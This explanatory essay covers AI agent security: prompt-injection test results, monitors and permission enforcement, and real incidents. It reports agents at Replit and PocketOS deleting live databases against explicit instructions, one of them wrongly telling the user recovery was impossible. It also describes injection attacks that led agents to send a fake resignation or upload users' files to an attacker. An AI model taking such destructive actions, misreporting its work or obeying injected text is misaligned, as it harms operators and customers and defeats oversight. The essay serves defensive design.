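The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports results for both fixed and adaptive attacks. The security firm Gray Swan supplied the fixed set, selecting 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Against Fable 5.1, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

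Anthropic warns in the same document that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. It also reports results from Gray Swan's automated attacker, a program that learns from its successes and failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks. Anthropic ran each test with and without detectors that look for injected instructions in what the agent reads.

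| Attack on Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker, no detectors | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| First attacker, detectors on | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, no detectors | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, detectors on | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

In both tests, the detectors stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But against the stronger attacker, they reduced the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack only from 38 to 36. This is a large improvement for an operator who wants to reduce the total harm from incidents, but almost no improvement for one who must prevent every successful attack.

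All of the stronger attacker's successes came through the older Claude Opus 4.8. When a classifier detects a request that might help a hacker, Anthropic's product passes it to that model, as it did with about 64% of requests in the test without detectors. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier had already removed many requests, which may have been the more dangerous ones. Passing requests to the older model also meant that a safeguard against misuse made injection easier. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

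Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually can't train on the exact system they will attack, and somebody is more likely to notice them if they try repeatedly. Neither the 56.87% nor the 0.1% is therefore a forecast of what will happen to customers. The ranking of settings also changes between tests. With the fixed attacks, Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through its graphical interface, but when Gray Swan's trained attacker targeted that setting, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

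Failure rates for OpenAI's models also vary with the method of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks made directly through chat and a higher one for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. For the earlier GPT-5.2, VentureBeat cites tests by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% when the attacker spread them over several messages.

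### Long deployments

Even without an attacker, a small risk of error can add up over many requests. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day, it will handle about 1.1 million in three years. With one disastrous error per million requests, the chance of at least one disaster in that time is about 67%. To keep the chance below 1%, the shop would need an error rate of about one in 110 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent was that reliable would take about 330 million test requests without a disastrous error, and the tests would have to resemble the requests the agent later receives.

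One well-known accident happened without an attacker. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was testing a programming agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on changes and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also describes an instruction not to change code without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

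The freeze was only an instruction. The agent had access to the live database even though it was doing development work, so the deletion went through. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones and improved its system for restoring old versions. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

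The second accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* describes it based on posts by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database.

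When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken, including one against unrequested destructive actions. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one suggests that the instructions prohibited what the agent did.

The agent deleted the volume using an access token (a string that works like a password) from a file unrelated to its task. In a post that The Daily WTF quotes, Crane says PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete live data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered narrower tokens, but this one gave access to everything in the account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the difference obvious. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users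 could undo them, but the programming interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

The two accidents show that a clear prohibition can fail on a normal working day. We can't estimate from them how often agents disobey, because they became famous for going badly, and nobody has counted the times agents obeyed the same kind of instruction.

### Harms that are intolerable once

Neither company lost its data for good. Lemkin recovered the database himself, although the agent had wrongly told him this wouldn't work. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Railway restored PocketOS's data within days. Before that, Crane spent hours helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

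Whether a company can tolerate a deletion therefore depends partly on whether a copy survives. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The agent could still request the same deletion, but somebody would have two days to reverse it. Leaks are harder to undo because a company can't take back customers' addresses once a stranger has them, although it can cancel a stolen password.

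A critic could go further and deny that any finite harm is intolerable at every probability, since businesses accept a small chance that their warehouse will burn down. But insurers can estimate that chance from records of many fires, whereas attackers can search for wording that makes an agent cause harm. The third premise is easier to defend in a weaker form, in which some harms are so large that the operator would need a lower miss rate than any test could establish. This version applies to the loss of a company's only copy of its records, but not to a mistaken $40 refund.

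Permissions can fail too, but they are easier to test than a model's behavior. PocketOS thought its token could only manage domains, when it could also delete volumes. An engineer could have discovered this by trying the token on a spare volume, because Railway's interface handles a request the same way whatever reasoning led to it. No single test could have established that the model would never request a deletion.

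### What instructions and training do better

A credential allows an action regardless of context. Some privacy laws let customers demand that a company delete their data, so the shop may need an agent that deletes records on request. If the agent's account has the right to delete, the database will carry out improper deletions as well as proper ones. The model, however, can read the customer's message and tell a request to close an account from a complaint about a broken lamp.

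Permission rules can't single out many kinds of harm. An agent with permission to send messages can insult a customer, promise a guarantee the shop doesn't offer or call a dangerous heater safe, all with the same tool it uses for an ordinary apology. The shop could prevent these harms by removing the messaging tool, but then it would have no customer-service agent. The attacks that got past the strictest monitor in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation were also of this kind.

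Training also reduces how often the outer limits are needed. OpenAI says safety training defeats most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT. This is useful evidence, but it probably overstates how well the training works, because OpenAI may not notice attacks that succeed. To find such attacks first, OpenAI says it trained a language model to attack its browser agent. This attacker drafts an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacker revises the draft. In one attack it found, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that worked and released the new version, but did not publish the attacks' success rates before and after.

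Lowering the miss rate can help a lot, even without a guarantee. If strangers try 1,000 injections on the refund agent in a year, a miss rate of 5% means 50 successful attacks and a rate of 0.1% means one. A cap on refunds limits what each attack costs, but somebody still has to sort out all 50. Instructions are also quick to write, and sometimes they are the only safeguard available, such as when a supplier offers no narrower credential.

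However, operators may respond to more reliable agents by giving them wider access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. It also says that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the possible damage has grown. If the chance of a failure falls by 90% and the damage rises tenfold, the average loss stays the same, but the worst case is ten times as bad.

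### What each safeguard can promise

With a restricted credential, the shop can promise that no input from anyone will make this account delete a record. The promise holds only if the database enforces the account's permissions and the agent has no other way to delete records, such as a more powerful token in a nearby file. It does not cover how the agent uses the permissions it still has.

If the shop relies on instructions and training, it can only report how often harmful requests occur, such as one in a thousand on inputs like those in the tests. This rate helps it estimate ordinary losses and compare models. Anthropic has described even a 1% success rate for attacks on its browser agent as "meaningful risk".

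OpenAI recommends both instructing and limiting its browser agent. It advises users to give the agent specific tasks instead of broad ones, which makes attacks harder but does not eliminate the risk. It also advises keeping the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't require an account, so an injected instruction can't make the agent use an account there. Similarly, the shop can cap refunds in software and remove the agent's permission to delete records, while relying on the model to write a polite reply and judge whether the lamp in the photograph is cracked.

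## How do you work out the worst that an agent's permissions allow?

PocketOS lost its live database partly because it did not know what one of its tokens could do. Engineers can only promise that a limit will contain harm if they have worked out what the agent can still do within it. They can work out most of this from code, access rules and a few tests, without predicting what the model will choose.

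OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, distinguishes three things. An agent's reachable surface is everything it can read, do or contact. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious result it can bring about before it needs a separate decision, such as a manager's approval.

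### From a list to a worst case

The work can proceed in six steps.

1. List the agent's tools and credentials, and the arguments each tool accepts.
2. List the data the agent can read and the network addresses it can reach.
3. Trace what each item can cause, including effects through other programs and people.
4. Look for items that can do more harm together than separately.
5. Multiply by the number of times the agent can repeat an action before somebody stops it.
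6. Rate the outcomes and compare the worst with the harm the operator can tolerate.

The list should contain whatever the software accepts, which is often more than its designers intended. For the online shop's refund tool, an engineer would try a negative amount, an order from three years ago and an order that the shop has already refunded. The list should also include any credentials the agent could find, since the PocketOS agent took its token from a file unrelated to its task. It should include any data the agent could read as well, and Anthropic points out that a link inside a permitted folder can lead to a file outside it.

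Listing an agent's permissions only by service name is too coarse. OpenAI notes that searching support tickets, changing records and administering the ticketing system carry different risks, although one connection may allow all three. It recommends recording the expected effect of each capability.

Some effects are easy to miss because the action passes every technical check. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices pays to renew a subscription to document-signing software that is about to lapse. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but the payment commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. An engineer who listed only "can pay approved suppliers up to $500" would have overlooked the contract.

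### The refund agent in numbers

Suppose the shop has now limited each refund to $50, and its payment system accepts 20 refunds a minute. The last employee leaves at ten in the evening and the next arrives at six, so a fault can go unnoticed for eight hours. If v is the largest single loss, r the rate and t the time until somebody notices, the total loss can reach v · r · t:

$50 × 20 per minute × 480 minutes = $480,000.

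The shop then adds a ceiling of $2,000 a day. The agent can reach the ceiling in two minutes with 40 refunds, and the payment system rejects every request after that. The loss falls to $2,000, provided the ceiling covers any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, the agent can pay out $2,000 before midnight and another $2,000 after it in one unattended night.

The ceiling also reduces the most that slow detection can cost, from $60,000 for every hour a problem goes unnoticed to $2,000 for every day. A small drawback is that an attacker who uses up the ceiling leaves genuine customers waiting for their refunds.

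Customer data is as exposed as before, because the ceiling applies only to refunds. If the accounts tool answers 20 requests a minute, the agent can send a stranger the details of 9,600 customers overnight. To lower that number, the shop would have to change the accounts tool, for instance by making it return only the record of the customer who is writing.

### Permission and authority

The refund ceiling has another gap, which doesn't show up in a list of the agent's own tools. The shop's stock program orders a new lamp whenever a lamp refund is labeled "damaged". The agent could issue 9,600 such refunds of one cent each, which would cost $96, far below the ceiling. The stock program would then order 9,600 lamps at a wholesale price of $25 each, for a total of $240,000.

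Miller and Shapiro's 2003 paper *Paradigm Regained* explains this gap between permission and authority with two users, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read a file and to send messages to Bob, who has no permission to read the file. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file. His authority depends on both Alice's permissions and what she does with them.

An engineer can work out an upper limit on authority in two ways. The first is to look only at the permissions and assume that every program will do anything it is allowed to do. If no permitted route to an outcome exists, the engineer can rule it out; otherwise, it may be possible. The second is to also consider how some of the programs behave, which gives a tighter limit. Miller and Shapiro complain that three decades of formal research had treated all programs as hostile, and so had overlooked programs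 written to enforce a restriction.

The refund tool and the stock program follow fixed code, so an engineer can read them and count on what they do. The model's behaviour can't be predicted this way, so the engineer should assume it may request anything. Some harms also depend on how customers respond to the agent's messages, and the engineer shouldn't count on every customer to recognise a fake payment page.

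Miller and Shapiro also show that the authority a program needs can depend on how it receives its work. The Unix commands "cp" and "cat" can both copy one file to another. With "cp", the user supplies two file names and the program opens the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. With "cat", the user's command shell can open the two files first and hand them over, so the program needs access only to those two. The shop can similarly give its agent either a tool that looks up any customer or only the record that a conversation concerns.

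Miller and Shapiro find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege refers to permission or authority. The refund agent's permission to refund one cent looks negligible until you consider the agent's authority and count the cost of the lamps.

### Rating the outcomes

With the $2,000 ceiling in place, the shop might rate what remains like this, using invented figures for one unattended night.

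| Outcome | Largest size | Can the shop reverse it? | Who is harmed | When would somebody notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper refunds | $2,000 | Partly | The shop | Next morning |
| Unneeded lamps | $240,000 | Mostly, if the supplier cancels the order | The shop and its supplier | Next morning |
| Leaked customer details | 9,600 customers | No | Customers | Perhaps never |
| Links to a fake payment page | Everyone who writes that night | Rarely | Customers | Days later |

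The lamps are the largest loss in dollars, but a phone call to the supplier may undo most of it, whereas the addresses can't be retrieved. OpenAI likewise asks companies which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. It also warns against relying on approval at the last step. If an agent reads sensitive records and drafts a message, a person who checks the draft can stop it from being sent, but the agent has already read the records and may be able to disclose them another way.

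A single limit on tolerable harm is a poor fit for such a table, because somebody would have to decide how many dollars a leaked address is worth. The shop could instead require the agent to meet separate limits, such as no more than $5,000 in losses and no customer's details sent to anyone else. It also helps to record who would bear each harm, because the shop can accept a loss of its own money more readily than a risk on its customers' behalf.

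The time to detection needs particular care because the agent may be able to lengthen it. The six-agency guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an agent installs software updates and can write to almost any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Deleting the logs does little damage by itself, but if they would have revealed another attack within an hour, that attack may now run for weeks, which raises t in the formula for the refund loss.

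### What an approved address allows

Network addresses on the list can allow much more than is obvious, as Anthropic found with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work.

An outside report showed that this was enough to steal files. Hidden instructions in a file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's account on Anthropic's service. The network filter enforced its rule correctly and allowed the upload, because Anthropic's service was on its list of permitted destinations.

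Anthropic came to see each entry on the list as a "capability grant" rather than part of a filter on destinations, because approving an address makes every function behind it available. In this case, approval to contact the service had also allowed uploading files to anyone's account there.

Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account a request would use. A program inside the virtual machine now intercepts traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that machine's own session. Anthropic put the check there because its servers cannot tell a Cowork request from any other customer's, whereas the virtual machine has its session's token to compare against.

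An engineer at the shop should therefore replace the entry "payment provider" with a list of the functions the provider offers at that address. Besides refunds, these might include exporting transaction records or changing the bank account that receives the shop's takings. If the agent's credential works for those functions, they belong in the worst case, even though the shop approved the address only for refunds.

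### Dangerous combinations

Nobody can check every sequence of actions an agent could take. With 12 tools, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible sequences of ten calls, before counting the choice of arguments. Security engineers need a way to find the harmful sequences without checking every possible one.

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis in ChatGPT. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so an engineer can list the sources and sinks and look for routes between them. The refund agent's sources include customers' messages, attached photographs and order notes. Its sinks are issuing refunds, sending replies and changing customers' details.

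Agents tend to take in material from more sources than is first apparent. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports that its programming agent, Claude Code, acted on material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a settings file written by a stranger could make the program run commands at start-up. Anthropic changed the program to read such material only after the user has accepted the folder. In a separate incident, Anthropic's staff were discussing a successful malicious prompt on Slack, the workplace messaging service, when somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

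*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a short test for one family of these routes. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that can read private data, takes in text from untrusted sources and is able to send information out. People often create this combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also supply all three features. One tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, could read public comments from strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes.

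Willison thinks the way out is usually the easiest of the three to remove, and most suppliers that fixed such flaws did so by closing it. But ways out are easy to overlook. An agent can leak stolen data by loading an image from an attacker's site, or by showing the user a link that sends the data to the attacker when clicked.

The trifecta is a test for data theft and for nothing else, as Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged. An agent that pays false refunds may reveal no secrets. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widened the test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in any one session:

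- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant that could steal private data after reading a malicious spam message. The assistant could read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work without real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

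The refund agent has all three properties. The shop cannot remove A, because the agent's job is to read strangers' messages. It could restrict the accounts tool, but the payment system would still be a sensitive system. The shop therefore has to restrict C by having a member of staff approve refunds. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, expects this to be common. McKerchar argues that the abilities people want from agents are the ones that are dangerous in combination, and that trials have failed because companies restricted an agent until it was no longer useful.

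A hijacked agent with only A and C could also do damage without seeing any private data, but Meta's broad definition of B limits that damage. An agent without B has no access to any sensitive system, so it can only change things that matter little, such as files in a test environment. The rule is therefore stricter than it sounds. An agent that can alter anything important already has B and C, so the rule forbids it to read strangers' text unsupervised.

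The pair of B and C is a bigger problem for bounding the worst permitted action. The agents that deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS did so without an attacker, and an agent that reads only trusted text can make the same mistake while satisfying the Rule of Two. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. Trusted text is also hard to guarantee, since an employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise pasted in an attacker's prompt.

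Sessions can also affect one another. McKerchar describes a poisoned memory entry as a back door that loads in every session. One session could read a stranger's message and save part of it as a note. A later session with access to the payment system could then read the note and act on it. Each session might seem to have only two of the properties unless the designer counts saved notes as untrustworthy input.

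Finally, the Rule of Two treats each of the three properties as either present or absent, so a $5 refund and a $5 million transfer both count as changing something. The shop can use the rule to see that its combination of tools is dangerous, but it needs the calculation with rates, ceilings and detection times to find out how dangerous. Some designers also track where each piece of information came from, which can distinguish harmful routes from harmless ones more precisely than counting properties.

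### Authority that passes between agents

When several agents work together, each one's list has to include what it can get the others to do. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and stored contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust its actions.

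An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that the organisation had rated as low risk. The attacker uses carefully worded requests to get the purchasing agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The agent has become a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. No alarm sounds, and the logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own trusted identity, which delays detection.

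The organisation mistakenly rated the tool by its own permissions. The tool was not permitted to approve payments, but it could influence an agent that was. The organisation could have found this by drawing a diagram with a point for every agent, tool, program and person, and an arrow from x to y wherever x can influence what y does. A component's authority extends at most to everything that can be reached from it by following the arrows. In this diagram, an arrow runs from the minor tool to the purchasing agent, and more arrows run from that agent to the contracts, the payments and every agent that trusts the purchasing agent's output.

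The diagram can overstate the danger, because a program limits the influence that some arrows represent. If the payment system accepts only suppliers from a fixed list and pays each one at most $1,000 a week, an engineer can write those limits beside the arrow. Instructing one agent to be careful with another's messages does not justify writing a limit there, because the model might not follow the instruction.

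The diagram also goes out of date. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connection change data, and recommends keeping new functions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. A tool that runs on somebody else's computer is particularly hard to keep track of because, as Anthropic points out, its supplier can change what it does at any time after the customer has approved it.

### When the question has no general answer

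Following arrows is simple if the agents cannot add new ones. It is much harder if they can grant permissions, for instance by sharing a folder, issuing a token or starting another agent with its own tools. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies this problem using a matrix like Anderson's, in which each cell records a user's or program's rights over an object.

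Harrison and colleagues added a fixed set of commands that can change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it. They asked whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that did not already contain it. If no sequence can, the starting matrix is "safe" for that right. To make the question useful, they suggested first removing the users the owner trusts not to pass the right on.

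No algorithm can work out the worst that an agent's permissions allow for every system. The proof uses the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

1. Each user in the matrix stands for one cell of the tape and owns the user that stands for the next cell.
2. A user's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. If the machine is currently at that cell, another right records the machine's state.
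3. The commands change these rights just as the machine would change the tape, and create a new user whenever the machine reaches a fresh cell.
4. One chosen right appears in the matrix only if the machine enters its final state.

An algorithm that could always tell whether the chosen right will appear could therefore tell whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can do this for every Turing machine.

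Real computers have limited storage, so the question can be answered in principle, but not necessarily in practice. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete even without commands that create anything, so the time to solve it probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.

Miller and Shapiro say that people often misread this result as meaning that nobody can ever work out who may gain a right. It rules out a single method that works for all systems, but many particular systems remain easy to analyse. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which every command performs a single operation, though they considered such systems too limited to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof of how hard that restricted case is to solve.

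In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a more useful restricted model, called the take-grant model. The time needed to decide safety in this model grows only in proportion to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook. The model represents users and objects as points in a diagram, joined by arrows labeled with rights. A user with the "take" right over something can acquire any right it holds. A user with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the user holds. Users can also create new objects and give up rights.

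An analyst can find out whether a user could ever obtain a right by looking for a suitable chain of take and grant arrows leading to somebody who has it. Bishop notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that this works even if users can create unlimited new objects. The model has a few fixed rules for passing on rights, whereas Harrison and colleagues let a designer invent almost any rule.

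Bishop also extended the model to cover information, which can pass between users without either gaining a new permission. For example, one user can tell another anything by writing it to a file that the other can read. The refund agent could leak addresses this way by writing them into the delivery notes that an outside courier reads. An engineer who checked only whether the courier could get access to the accounts tool would miss this.

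However, a designer can bound the worst case without an exact answer. If A, the set of permitted action sequences, is too complicated to work out, the designer may be able to find a simpler set A′ that certainly contains it. If the worst outcome in A′ is tolerable, so is the worst outcome in A. Take a programming agent that can run any program it writes. Nobody can list everything those programs might do, but an engineer can list the files and addresses that the agent's sandbox allows them to reach, and assume that they will do whatever is possible with those. Some of the harms this assumption includes may be impossible in practice, but the designer accepts that inaccuracy because it errs on the safe side.

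This method fails if the simpler set has to be so large that its worst outcome is intolerable. An agent that can issue its own tokens may be able to reach anything its owner can, and an engineer who cannot rule this out has to assume it. Removing the power to issue tokens may then lower the estimate more than further analysis could, even if the agent would never have misused it. The same applies to removing the power to install tools, start other agents or edit access rules. The refund agent needs none of these powers, and if its three tools accept only a few kinds of request, one engineer can trace all the effects of those requests in an afternoon.

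## How are an agent's permissions enforced outside the model?

Once engineers have worked out what an agent should be able to do, the shop can enforce those limits outside the model. Each program that handles the model's requests can refuse any that exceed them. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends such limits because research on prompt injection is still maturing and detection alone is not dependable.

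### The path of a refund

Suppose an injected message has worked, and the model requests a $4,000 refund on the $40 lamp.

1. The model writes a structured request containing the name of the refund tool, an order number and the amount.
2. A program called the tool broker reads the request. It rejects the request if the agent has no such tool or if the arguments have the wrong form.
3. A policy check compares the request with the shop's rules and the order record. It finds a price of $40 and refuses.
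4. If the policy check has a bug and lets the request through, the broker attaches a credential for the payment provider. A credential that only allows reading transactions would make the refund fail here.
5. The tool's code runs under an operating system that limits which files and programs it can use.
6. The request leaves through a network filter, which passes traffic only to approved addresses.
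7. The payment provider applies its own rules, such as the $2,000 daily ceiling, and then pays or refuses.

The rule about prices belongs in step 3, where the software can look up the order. The operating system's rules cover files and programs, so they can't express what a lamp costs, but they do protect the policy check. If the agent could run its own code and get the payment credential, that code could contact the provider directly and skip steps 2 and 3.

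*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) compares six places to put an authorization check. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it has less information about the task, often little beyond a valid credential.

In one invented example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The task permits the assistant only to read the calendar, so a policy check refuses the salary lookup and then the email, without having to recognise the instruction as an attack.

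Checks in other places have different limits. A check inside the email tool can detect that the recipient is outside the company, but not whether the user asked for the message. The email service receives a valid token, so it must either refuse all outside mail or send this message. A check in the program that coordinates the agent's work can trace the request back to the invitation, but a helper agent with its own route to the email service would bypass it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several checks along the path, including one at the service itself.

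### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

A policy check limits the worst case only if the agent can't change the policy. Suppose the refund limit is in a settings file that the agent can edit. The agent can raise the limit to $10,000 and then request a $4,000 refund, which the check will approve. The set A then contains everything the system would do under any policy the agent can write.

Approvals have the same weakness. A message that leads the agent to request a large refund can also lead it to approve it. A second agent adds little protection if it runs the same model and reads the same message.

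*ClawLess* (2026), a security design that assumes a malicious agent, formally requires that code in the sandbox have no permission the agent lacks, and that the agent have none its monitor lacks. Software checks each proposed policy against rules like these and alerts the developer to violations. In the system that Millstone and colleagues built, the data owner limits what any agent may do, and each agent's policy can only narrow those limits. They prove, under stated conditions, that no agent's policy can exceed the owner's limits and that the order in which the rules match makes no difference.

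Claude Code is looser in this respect. According to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, it combines the lists of writable folders from different settings files, so a user or a project can add folders to those the company's settings allow. This suits programmers, who often need access to another folder. But an agent that could write to one of those files might widen its own limits, so it must not have write access to them.

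### From a rule to a credential

A limit can also be lost between programs even when each one does its own job correctly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records the content and recipient correctly, but the system then issues a token that permits sending mail in general. The mail service accepts the token as valid and would deliver any message to anyone.

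The policy holds only if the credentials and checks together block every effect it forbids. The shop could meet this condition with a token that works for only one order and one amount. If the payment provider offers only a general refund token, the price check has to run before every use of that token, and the agent must never hold the token itself.

### Files, networks and credentials

File isolation limits what an agent can read or damage, and network isolation limits where it can send what it has read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why an agent that runs code needs both. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent can send out the keys that log its user in to other machines. Without file isolation, it can alter the system to escape the sandbox and gain network access. The operating system applies both limits to every program that the agent's commands start, so the agent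 can't avoid them by writing a script.

Egress control doesn't stop an agent from leaking data through an approved address. In one case, Claude uploaded files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service, which was on the approved list. Claude Code's built-in filter also relies on the site name that a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to give an approved name and reach a different site. Companies that need stronger protection can install a filter that decrypts and inspects outgoing traffic.

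Credentials can stay outside the sandbox even when the agent needs them. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, it sends changes to GitHub through a proxy (a program that relays traffic). The sandbox holds only a limited credential for the proxy. The proxy checks that the changes are going to the right branch (a working version of the project), then attaches the real GitHub token.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the company's system for running agents on software projects. GitHub assumes an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. A hijacked agent that can run commands could search its machine for secrets and post them in a public comment, so GitHub keeps even the key for the language model in a separate container.

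The agent can still misuse whatever the proxy permits. For example, a refund agent that never holds the payment token can use the refund tool to pay the wrong customer, but it can't give the token to someone who could use it later from another computer.

Narrow, short-lived tokens limit the damage from a leak. Abdelwahab explains that Railway can issue a token for a single environment within one project. A token limited to PocketOS's staging environment presumably could not have deleted the live database. The cloud version of Claude Cowork gives its sandbox only tokens that Anthropic sets to expire within hours. A program can still do a lot in that time, and without a ceiling, a thief with the shop's payment token could take $60,000 in an hour.

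Operators can also withdraw a token early, which stops new requests but, as Zhou and Zhang point out, doesn't cancel requests the service has already accepted. Issuing and withdrawing permissions for each task is inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as the Frontier Model Forum's example of an agent that updates a calendar from its user's inbox every day.

### Caps that several agents share

Caps limit how many times an agent can repeat an action. GitHub's system, for example, can restrict an agent to three pull requests (proposed changes to a project) per run. A project can still receive any number of pull requests if nobody limits the number of runs.

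A cap also has to apply to the combined actions of all the agents that share it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that passes the job to two helpers, each with permission to buy one. Both helpers stay within their limits, but the user gets two items. The shop could overspend in a similar way. Suppose its agents have paid out $1,960 of the day's $2,000 limit, and two copies of the refund agent each request $40 at the same moment. If both checks read the total before either payment goes through, both pass and the shop pays out $2,040. To prevent this, the payment system has to check the remaining sum and reserve the refund amount in one indivisible step.

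Retries can also push spending over a cap. If a refund request times out, the sender can't tell whether the payment went through. Ordinary software repeats the request with the same identifier, which lets the service recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead replace the request with two $20 refunds, whose new identifiers prevent the service from recognising them as duplicates. Zhou and Zhang recommend treating the original sum as possibly spent until the service confirms what happened.

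Information is harder to add up than money. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits an agent's combined use of information to what its task requires. The shop can cap how many customer records the agent opens in a day, but it has no comparable way to cap what somebody could infer from combining them.

### Delay and reversal

Delaying an action gives people and software time to check it before it takes effect. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

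GitHub builds the delay into every run. The agent can read a project but can't change it, and its proposed changes go into a buffer. After the agent exits, ordinary software discards any kind of change the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces the caps, and removes secrets and unwanted links. A separate job with narrow permissions then applies the remaining changes.

*Cordon* (2026) describes a system that can roll back changes to local data and holds emails and other outside effects until the whole batch has passed its checks.

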